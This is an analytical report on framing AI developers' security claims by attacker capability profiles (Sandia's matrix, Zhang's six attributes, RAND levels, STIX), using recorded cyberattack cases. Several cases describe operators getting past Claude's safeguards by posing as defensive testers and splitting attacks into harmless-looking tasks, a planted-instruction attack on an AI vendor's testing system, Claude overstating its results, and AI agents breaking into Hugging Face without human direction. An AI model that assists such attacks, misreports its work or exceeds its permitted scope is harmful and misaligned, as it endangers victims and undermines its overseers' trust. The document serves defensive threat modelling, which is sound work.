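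A developer who leaves states out because the model adds little to their capabilities therefore has to rely on indirect tests and expert opinion to show the absence of a larger effect. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is nearly true for states, but it is too sweeping for ordinary novices, because a large enough trial could bound their chance of success.

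## What recorded attacks show about identity and capability

A developer who claims security against "criminals" but not "state actors" assumes that readers can roughly tell what attackers can do from who they are. We can check this assumption against recorded attacks. In 2013 the Defense Science Board suspected that strong attackers would often use weak methods and that good tools would reach weaker groups, and both have happened repeatedly since.

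### States using ordinary methods

For years, Chinese state-sponsored hackers, including Salt Typhoon, operated inside telecommunications networks around the world. In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and twelve other countries reported that the hackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. Staying hidden in a telephone network takes patience and detailed knowledge of routers, but a competent criminal could have got in the same way.

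The next month Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely on its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group labelled GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, such as scanning a server or checking a password. Claude mapped the network, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back to a human, who approved the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

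Nearly all of GTG-1002's hacking tools were open-source programs that anyone can download. The group built the software connecting them to Claude, which took engineering skill but no secret knowledge. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, counted 30 attack techniques in the operation, and several accounts they rated low-risk had used more. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score because of how it chained the techniques together.

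A Russian group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a closer test, because Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR hackers whom the Pentagon's Joint Staff gives as an example of its top tier. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It abused genuine sign-in pages to get into diplomats' email, and it used stolen administrator passwords to redirect guests on hotel WiFi to pages carrying malware. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. The group was well equipped, with a set of iPhone exploits, but much of its work was phishing and password theft, which a developer's safeguards against criminals ought to hinder anyway.

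Some state operatives have very little skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western technology companies, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. Earlier workers had trained for years at universities such as Kim Il Sung University. The newer operatives did not seem able to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers.

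According to RAND's scores, getting an agent hired is hard for anyone below OC4. The North Korean operatives did get hired, although they wanted salaries and an AI company might vet its staff more carefully.

### Strong tools in other hands

The US National Security Agency is widely believed to have written EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a patch. Within weeks criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency miners on other people's computers. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals that May, also spread through EternalBlue, as did NotPetya in June. The criminals needed only an internet connection and victims who hadn't updated Windows, not the skill to write the exploit.

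In a more recent case, which involved no public leak, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in one year. In February 2025 Google's researchers captured parts of it from a customer of a commercial surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors. By the end of the year a profit-driven group operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance sites, where it attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets to empty.

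Anyone who judged the last group by its code would have placed it among the best attackers in the world, since its most advanced exploits used unpublished techniques. But the group carelessly deployed a debugging version of the kit on at least one site, which exposed the developers' internal code names, including "Coruna". Google's researchers don't know how the kit changed hands but suspect a market in second-hand exploits. The kit worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, so an owner who had installed later updates was safe from it. A claim that excludes "attackers with zero-days" would therefore cover the Chinese group's attacks, although some of the exploits were probably zero-days when earlier attackers used them.

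Like Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit DarkSword has spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state-sponsored groups had used it since at least November 2025. DarkSword is also what Anthropic found in the Russian group's toolkit.

Other groups have breached large companies without advanced tools. Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, broke into Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung and Okta in early 2022. Its members bought stolen passwords, offered employees money for access, took over phone numbers to intercept login codes, and sent staff repeated login requests until somebody approved one. In 2023 an English jury found that Arion Kurtaj, then 18, had carried out some of the group's attacks, including one on the video game company Rockstar, which he hacked from a hotel room while on bail,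 after the police had taken his laptop.

Lapsus$ relied on one member's free evenings for work that a state would give to a salaried department. But the group was good at talking to people, and RAND's experts rated tricking staff as a strong method even for amateurs. A company that had planned for "teenagers" would probably have expected a technical attack and trained its help desk last.

### Beginners and lone operators with AI

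Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a UK-based ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 for packages with strong encryption and features for evading detection. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The case shows that a beginner could make and advertise such a product, but Anthropic reported no victims, so how well the ransomware worked is unclear.

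A second criminal in the same report, GTG-2002, knew much more. This attacker gave Claude a file of preferred techniques and a cover story that the work was authorised testing. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, stole passwords, disguised malware as Microsoft programs, and read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

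In February 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported a larger campaign by someone with less skill. In under six weeks the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, using several commercial AI services to help with every stage. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, with no second login step. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

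The newest cases, in Anthropic's 2026 report, include people who found new flaws. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. The flaw let an outsider create an administrator account. Of the 42 targets, at least 14 lost control of some internal system. The hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

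Another group in the report doesn't fit the usual labels. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group ran AI agents around the clock to search for flaws in security products and network equipment, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and part of it collected military documents that would interest a government. But the students did their hands-on intrusions against victims inside China, which one wouldn't expect of a Chinese spy agency. If a security claim excludes "state actors", it is unclear whether it excludes this group.

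Criminals have also targeted AI companies directly. A Russian-speaking extortionist planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system, and the system revealed its passwords and keys. The attacker then tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether skill predicts danger by analysing 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk and technical skill. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

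The figure needs some caution because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the company designed its own risk score, which combines how much the model helped with how much harm could follow. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. The correlation could be stronger among attackers in general than among people caught misusing one company's model.

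Anthropic goes further in the 2026 report, concluding that intent now separates states from criminals more than sophistication does. Its cases partly support this. AI has done work that used to require a large team, and the hacktivist, the extortionists and the Russian spies all organised their work in similar ways. But the Russian group also had two families of custom Windows malware, an iPhone kit and access to several companies that run hotel WiFi. States can also use agents, burglars and telephone intercepts, which chatbots don't provide.

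### Who named the attackers, and how firmly

If identity is to do any work in a claim, somebody has to establish it. The table shows who did so in these cases.

| Case | Attacker named | Who named it, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications networks | Chinese state-sponsored groups | Agencies of 13 countries, without hedging; they also named three Chinese companies |
| WannaCry | North Korea | The US and British governments, about half a year later or more |
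| Lapsus$ | Teenagers, some of them by name | An English jury |
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic, firmly, with no published evidence of who the sponsor was |
| Midnight Blizzard case | Russian state-linked spies | Anthropic, as "consistent with" other reports |
| Coruna | A surveillance company's customer, then suspected Russian spies, then criminals in China | Google Threat Intelligence Group; the kit's maker is unnamed |
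| FortiGate devices | A Russian-speaking criminal or small group | Amazon, which found no link to state resources |
| WordPress flaw | One French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic, without a name |

Only the Lapsus$ case went before a court. In most of the others, a company attributed the attack using evidence that outsiders can't inspect. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution of GTG-1002, but readers can't verify this. Anthropic does have one advantage over most investigators, since it can read the attackers' instructions to the model, whereas a victim usually sees only what the attackers did.

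Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The phrase "attribution is what states make of it" sums up their account. At the tactical level, investigators interpret technical traces, which takes judgment as well as science. At the operational level, they combine those traces with other information to explain the whole attack. At the strategic level, leaders decide how much certainty they need and what to announce, depending on the political stakes.

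*The Sony hacking scandal and the blame game* (Japan Times, 2015), drawing on Rid and Buchanan, notes that an attacker can fake the language found in malicious code or the working hours the code suggests. Anthropic relied partly on this sort of evidence in its 2025 report on an attacker who had spent nine months targeting Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. It called the attacker Chinese because of the language used, the methods and the fit between the targets and China's interests. All three indicators could be accurate, and language is harder to fake over nine months than in one file. But language is weak evidence of who employs the attacker, and a security claim that excludes state actors depends on that fact.

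Companies and governments have their own reasons for attributing attacks publicly or staying silent. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* observes that the decision to attribute publicly depends on the political stakes, and that organisations outside government may lack the incentive to do it. The private evidence about Coruna is awkward because, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026), the mobile security company iVerify found similarities between the kit and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. Similar code may come from the same developers, from people who changed jobs or from copying, so the similarities are a lead but don't establish who made the kit.

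AI removes some of the clues investigators have used to identify attackers. Anthropic noted in 2025 that code written with a model's help reflects the model's style, which makes its human author harder to recognise. By 2026 it had concluded that investigators could no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to work out who was behind it.

#### "Sophisticated"

In *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017), Buchanan argued that people use "sophisticated" loosely, mixing technical quality, such as new exploits, with operational quality, such as good planning and knowledge of the target. Victims also have a motive to use the word, because a breach by a sophisticated attacker looks less like their fault.

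Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 calls the operation "highly sophisticated" and later explains that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Both statements are fair if the first is about organisation and the second about technique, but a reader who sees only the first will imagine an attacker with more advanced techniques. Developers who exclude "sophisticated actors" from their security claims therefore need to say which kind of sophistication they mean.

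### AI systems as attackers

In the cases described so far, a person chose the target and used the AI model as a tool, so the person was the attacker. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human attacker directing them.

Identity labels were written for people and organisations, and they fit such an attacker poorly. The agents belonged to an American company and were not a state, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. A claim that covers criminals and excludes states does not make clear whether it covers the agents. Adding "AI agents" as another identity would put a weak chatbot with a web browser in the same class as a system that outperforms most professional hackers.

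A description of capability carries over to AI agents more easily than an identity label does, because a tester can measure an agent's capability directly. The UK AI Security Institute does this on a "range", a simulated company network in which taking full control requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly monitored companies. Developers have released stronger models since.

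Access is harder to describe for an agent than for a person. An outside hacker has to break in, but an agent that works for the developer may start with passwords, computing power and permission to run code. It is as skilled as an outside agent built on the same model, but much more likely to reach the weights. The developer can also change an agent's access in an afternoon, so anyone making a security claim about such attackers has to specify which permissions they are assuming.

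### What headcount and hours measure

In 2024, the headcounts and durations in RAND's levels were a reasonable measure of how much skilled work an attacker could do, but they are less reliable when software does most of that work.

In Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, finding and exploiting one weakness took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a human operator's. That is roughly 6 to 120 hours of machine work for each hour of human work, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. The operator could also attend to another target while Claude was busy, so one person can do what the scheme would count as the work of several. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying much the same about GTG-2002. He was talking about a skilled attacker replacing a team of skilled attackers, which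 is a narrower claim than saying anyone could do it.

The French-speaking hacktivist matches OC2 in headcount and time, since that tier describes one person working for several weeks. But the hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations, found a new flaw and built custom software, which looks more like the work of a small team. The operation could be rated OC2 or OC3, depending on whether the reader counts the people involved or the work done.

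Budgets have a similar problem. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys to AI services, and affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The victims paid for the computing, so a $10,000 limit on the attacker's spending would not have limited how much AI the attacker used.

Elapsed time matters even more in the Common Criteria, where evaluators convert it into points. Suppose an expert needs six months to break a product, with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access. The attack scores 17 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 23, and the product can still pass at VAN.4. If an AI model let a merely proficient person do the same work in one month (an invented speed-up), the attack would score 4 and 3, a total of 7, and the same product, unchanged since certification, would fail at every level.

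An evaluator can keep the numbers meaningful by measuring work in the time a skilled human would need without AI, as the Institute did with its 20 hours. "One hundred people for a year" would then mean that amount of human work, whether people or AI did it. The drawback is that someone has to re-estimate, for each new generation of models, how many real people and how much computing the work requires.

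Clock time still matters to defenders because they have to respond before an attack finishes. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would be too late to stop a breach that fast, however few people were involved. Speed can also expose the attackers, because no human sends several requests a second for hours.

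### Attacks nobody published

All these cases are attacks that somebody detected and chose to describe. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, and it can see only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. Lapsus$ is famous partly because its members boasted on a public channel, and a quieter group with the same methods might not appear on any list.

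The bias probably makes states look less capable than they are, and beginners more capable. Most of the strongest state attacks stay secret, as RAND's interviewees said, and the attacks that surface are disproportionately the careless ones. Beginners who ask a chatbot for ransomware and fail rarely become case studies, so the published cases show the beginners who got furthest.

Cases chosen this way can show that an exception exists, but not how common it is. They can refute a rule such as "criminals don't have advanced iPhone exploits", but not the weaker belief that states are more capable than criminals on average, which is probably still true. Another reason for care is that exploits can stay hidden for a long time. Google's researchers first caught part of Coruna in February 2025, but the kit contains exploits for iPhone software from as far back as 2019, and nobody has published who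 was using them in between.

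## Describing attackers by several attributes instead of one scale

With a single rank, readers would have to guess whether a "medium" attacker is medium at everything or strong in some ways and weak in others. The rank would not show the combination of simple tools and persuasive members that made Lapsus$ dangerous. An attacker profile rates several attributes separately. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built such a scheme in 2007 to help protect power grids, and Zhang built one in 2026 for testing AI models.

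### Sandia's generic threat matrix

Sandia left out attackers' names for a practical reason. Electricity companies needed to know what attackers could do, but most of the detailed information about the strongest attackers was classified. In *Categorizing Threat*, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) designed a table that an intelligence analyst could use to warn a company about a "Level 3" threat without revealing which group had which ability. They added that the table "removes the assumptions that come with names", and blamed those assumptions on the media and personal opinion.

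Sandia's own attack testers made the same change. Their older models had categories such as "Nation-State" and "Cyber Terrorist", and the newer ones used "threat levels not adversary names" (Sandia Corporation, *Red Team Metrics*, 2008). *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), also from Sandia, criticized labels such as "nation states" and "script kiddies" for reinforcing "preconceived notions regarding motivation and resources".

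The matrix has seven columns. Three describe commitment:

- **Intensity** is what the attackers will risk. At High they accept any consequence, including deaths, at Medium they accept prison, and at Low they accept neither.
- **Stealth** is how well they keep their goal, structure and operations secret.
- **Time** is how long they can spend preparing.

The other four attributes describe resources: the number of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access, meaning the ability to place a group member inside a restricted system.

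| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
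| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

The attributes allow 3,888 combinations (3⁵ × 4²), but Duggan and colleagues kept only eight as rows of the matrix and numbered them by danger, which makes it a single scale again. An analyst whose attacker fits no row picks the nearest one. Mateski and colleagues defend the small number of rows as an advantage, since choosing among eight is much easier than searching thousands of combinations. They concede that MITRE's Cyber Prep can describe an attacker with high capability and low intent, which none of Sandia's rows can.

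Even Sandia's eight levels don't form a strict order. A Level 2 attacker has more time and better physical knowledge than a Level 3 attacker but knows less about computers. Six of the 28 possible pairs of levels conflict in this way. Sandia's ranking of those pairs is a judgement about which attribute matters more, and a company that worries only about hacking might reasonably reverse Levels 2 and 3.

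The definitions also tie some attributes together. High knowledge requires the ability to run training and research programmes, so a brilliant person working alone can't score High. Duggan and colleagues assume that lone attackers won't have High intensity because they are "not likely to be self-sacrificing", but a defender would be unwise to rely on that generalisation.

### Zhang's six attributes

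Zhang lists the ratings without combining them into an overall rank. In his scheme, "technical sophistication" means skill with AI models, while skill at hacking or microbiology counts as prior domain knowledge. An excellent hacker whose only experience with AI models is asking a chatbot questions therefore scores low on technical sophistication and high on prior domain knowledge.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
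|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts existing services | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation (C) | 1 to 4 people | About 4 to 12, informal leader | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
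| Infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted, through an institution | Its own, built for the purpose | Large, lasting facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |

Zhang based the money thresholds on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The 2010 stabbing of a British MP cost about $75 at most. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost under $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

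The time thresholds have weaker support. For physical attacks, Zhang used a database of American terrorism cases, but only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates. A quarter of those 272 plots took 286 days or more. For hacking, he used Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices them. The median was 14 days in 2025. That number depends on the defenders' alertness as well as the attackers' patience, and it excludes preparation time. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack and treats them as rough guides.

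### Why most profiles can't be ranked

Five attributes with five tiers each and a sixth with four tiers give 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible attacker profiles. One profile clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. When two profiles differ and neither outranks the other, each is higher on at least one attribute.

Zhang's example of an unusual attacker is a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience. He describes the cell only in words, so the tiers given for it below are illustrative, as are those for the well-funded group with no expertise. Zhang wrote the profiles in the last two rows himself.

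| Attacker | S | P | C | I | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist cell | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Well-funded group without expertise | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Criminal group of five, after quick profit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of these four outranks any of the others. Adding up their tiers would not rank them reliably, because the sum treats a step in money as worth exactly a step in knowledge. It would put the well-funded group first with 17 points and the cell third with 14. But the cell is probably more dangerous if the obstacle is delicate laboratory work, and the funded group if it is renting a large amount of computing power. The group could also hire an expert, but it would need to find a willing one, and the search might attract the police.

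Most pairs of profiles cannot be ranked, because neither profile is at least as high as the other on all six attributes. Suppose we draw two profiles at random. On each of the five attributes with five tiers, the first profile is at least as high as the second in 15 of the 25 pairs of tiers, or 60%. On infrastructure, which has four tiers, it is at least as high in 10 of 16, or 62.5%. The chance that the first profile is at least as high on all six attributes is therefore 0.6⁵ × 0.625, or about 4.9%. The same is true of the second profile, so only about 9.7% of pairs can be ranked.

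The calculation treats every profile as equally common. Among real attackers, money, people and equipment tend to go together, so more than 9.7% of pairs of real attackers can probably be ranked. But a single scale can hold at most 24 of the 12,500 profiles without trading one attribute against another, because it takes 23 steps to get from the weakest profile to the strongest by raising one attribute one tier at a time. To place any other profile on the scale, somebody has to decide how much money makes up for a lack of knowledge, or how many months make up for a lack of people. The Common Criteria make that decision openly in a points table, while RAND leaves it to readers, who choose the level that fits best.

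Zhang recommends different tests for the researcher and the criminal group, though a developer might call both "moderately capable" and run the same test. The researcher already has the knowledge, so Zhang recommends testing whether a model helps people with doctoral training plan a project. For the criminal group, he recommends testing whether the model supplies missing knowledge about a target over several sessions.

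### RAND's levels as profiles

RAND's operational capacity levels translate roughly into Zhang's tiers. The translation below is unofficial and omits technical sophistication, because RAND's levels don't measure attackers' skill with AI models. Domain knowledge here means knowledge of hacking.

| RAND level | P | C | I | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| OC3, ten outside professionals | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
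| OC3, an insider | 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | Not stated |
| OC4 | 4 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The profiles separate the insider from the ten outside professionals, whom RAND put together in OC3.

But the profiles don't clearly separate the top levels of RAND's scale. OC4's budget of $10 million is the boundary between Zhang's two highest money tiers, and OC5's $1 billion is in the upper one. An operation with $11 million, 101 people and just over a year would get the same ratings as OC5 for organisation, money and time, although OC5 has about ninety times the money and ten times the people. Zhang calls his top money tier preliminary because records of such expensive operations are rare. The missing distinction matters less for the weapons and hacking tests he had in mind than for theft by a leading state, which RAND was studying. The scheme allows new tiers, so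 anyone who needs the distinction could add a sixth for money.

A bigger problem for claims about theft is that Zhang ranks access and equipment on the same scale. An insider's position falls in the second infrastructure tier and owning equipment in the third, so a gang with its own servers ranks above an employee who has permission to use the model's weights. Sandia's matrix avoids this by rating access in a separate column, and a developer describing thieves would benefit from including that column.

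### Rewriting "state actors are out of scope"

Suppose that a developer's misuse claim currently ends with the words "state actors are out of scope". The developer could write this instead:

*This claim covers any group of up to twelve people, whoever they are and whoever pays them. They may have some specific expertise in the harmful field but can't carry out and troubleshoot the work alone. They can build software around the model but can't alter its weights. They have their own equipment but no large facility, and they spend up to $1 million and six months. The claim does not cover anyone who exceeds any of these limits.*

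The limits are S3, P3, C2, I3, F3 and T4 in Zhang's notation. They change which attackers the claim covers. A ministry that pays ten recent graduates to misuse the model was out of scope and is now covered, provided that they stay within the limits. The new wording excludes Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with $69 million. The old wording implied that the developer could defend against the cult, because it was not a state.

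The claim now covers 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 648 profiles, about 5% of the total. If more of any attribute never makes an attacker less successful, the developer only needs to test the strongest of these profiles, because no other covered attacker would do better. A company could hire twelve people who match the limits and see what they achieve in six months. At $100,000 a year each, their wages would come to $600,000.

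That assumption can fail. Duggan and colleagues point out that spending money on outside knowledge or access can make a group easier to detect. A careful tester would therefore add a few smaller, quieter groups.

If the developer meant to leave out only large government programmes, it could limit the exclusion to groups that meet all four of these conditions: more than thirty people, their own specialised facilities, over $1 million and over six months. Only 200 of the 12,500 profiles do. The claim would then have to hold against the other 12,300, including a group of thirty of the world's best microbiologists with $50 million and three years, which would be covered because it has only thirty people. The strongest attackers covered would fall into four types, each just short of one condition and at the maximum on everything else. A trial on novices provides almost no evidence about any of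 them. The term "state actors" made it hard to see the gap between the attackers the developer meant to exclude and those it had evidence about.

#### What the new wording leaves out

The rewritten claim omits what the attackers want. Twelve chemists with $1 million have the same profile whether they plan to sell illegal drugs or poison a city. Sandia's intensity column partly covers motivation, since it includes the risks attackers will accept, but it doesn't include their aim.

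The number of attempts is also missing, as it is from RAND's levels. The developer would have to state it separately, because a government could pay fifty teams of twelve people, each inside the boundary.

State employees may also have legal cover. Their own police won't arrest them, and their government may be able to order a telephone company to cooperate. A developer can capture some of this in a profile by listing it as an ability, such as by adding that the attackers "cannot legally compel our staff or suppliers to help them". Deterrence is harder to capture, because a profile doesn't show whether the attacker has anything a government could threaten.

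### Turning a profile into a test

Zhang wants developers to choose the profile before they test and to design the test around it. If the attacker is assumed to know the first steps of a task, the evaluators should supply those steps, so that the result doesn't depend on work the attacker wouldn't need help with. If the attacker has months, the participants should get time to learn the test environment. The tools and laboratory equipment should match the infrastructure tier.

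He also proposes that developers put full profiles in their safety policies, that independent auditors check whether the tests match them, and that a public registry record each profile before the results are known. The registry idea comes from medicine and economics, where researchers register their plans so that they can't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Without a registry, a developer whose model failed a test against skilled users could claim that its concern had always been beginners.

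Zhang argues for a shared list of attributes by analogy with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. In one study, the scores from six agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the disagreement arose because the agencies had chosen different attributes. Safety tests could diverge in the same way. Two laboratories might both report on "biological risk" while one imagines a student and the other a professor. A shared list would not make them agree on which attacker to worry about, but readers could see which one each laboratory had in mind.

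### False precision, guesswork and old prices

Labels such as "advanced" and "skilled" are still subjective when someone attaches a number to them. Mateski and colleagues want a good measure to rule out subjective interpretation, and they quote the security specialist Andrew Jaquith's view that subjective scores converted into numbers are "functionally equivalent to ratings". They also concede that most organisations still use such scales for attributes like motivation.

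Zhang's own examples show how easily an attacker can be given the wrong tier. He rates the graduate researcher S2, which he defines as running one's own copy of a model, but he describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits S1. He says the criminal group has "intermediate" skill with AI but rates it S3, which he calls "Advanced". He also gives the group's rented infrastructure the tier meant for attackers who own theirs. If Zhang can be off by a tier, two companies using his scheme separately could easily differ by one or two.

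The thresholds can also imply more precision than anyone has. An attacker with $49,000 is not meaningfully weaker than one with $51,000, though they fall into different tiers. Zhang allows ranges, such as T1 to T3 for anyone with up to a month, and a range better reflects what is known when evidence is limited.

Rating a real attacker after an incident is harder still. Mateski and colleagues note that network records can show an attack without showing how many people were behind it. Investigators have to infer the attributes from other clues, such as whether the intruder altered the logs, came back several times, or used malware that antivirus programs already recognised. Duggan and colleagues tried this with the attacks that knocked Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites offline in 2007. Using news reports and assuming that a single organisation was responsible, they placed the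 attacker in Levels 1 to 3. They warned that the analysis would need redoing if several organisations were involved. This was plausible, because somebody had posted instructions on Russian-language websites for joining the attacks.

This objection is much weaker against a claim that sets limits on attackers' attributes in advance. The developer chooses those limits and then has to measure only its own testers, not an unknown attacker, and the testers' qualifications, budget and working days are on record. Such a claim is harder to enforce after a breach than to test beforehand, because the developer and its critics could still argue about whether the attacking group had twelve members or twenty.

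The thresholds will also go out of date. Sandia left money out of its levels because the value of currency changes over time, and treated it as a way to strengthen other attributes. Zhang's dollar figures will need adjusting for inflation and, more urgently, for the price of AI. He cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when given more computing power, so the same $50,000 will buy a stronger attack as computing gets cheaper. Running one's own model may also stop indicating skill once an app does it in one click. His organisation tiers count people but not AI agents, so a group of three with a hundred agents is still in the lowest tier. If a claim dates its thresholds, readers can at least judge how outdated they are.

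### STIX keeps the label and the rating apart

Security companies and governments share information about attackers in a standard language called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which has separate fields for identity and skill. Zhang counts twelve types of attacker in its vocabulary, such as "criminal" and "terrorist"; seven roles, such as "malware-author" and "sponsor"; and seven levels of sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic.

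*Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page from a copy of the earlier version 2.0, explains why resources have another field. A highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill "might have the resources of an organized crime ring". An analyst can therefore record a poor expert, a rich beginner or an unskilled state employee without contradiction.

The top level, "strategic", describes an attacker who can influence supply chains to put weaknesses into products. The Defense Science Board reserved that ability for states, whereas an analyst using STIX could give the same rating to a corrupt chip manufacturer and record its type in a separate field. But planting a flaw in a supply chain takes money and a position in the chain as well as skill, so even this field mixes attributes.

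Zhang points out that these fields are mainly labels for sharing intelligence and contain no budgets or headcounts that someone could use to design a test. He did borrow the order of the sophistication levels for his own tiers of AI skill.

STIX is most useful when tools pass from one group to another. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), the current version of the standard, defines one link between malware and its author and another between malware and its users. An analyst recording the Coruna iPhone kit could list both the suspected Russian spies and the criminals in China as users, give the two groups different skill ratings, and leave the author blank.
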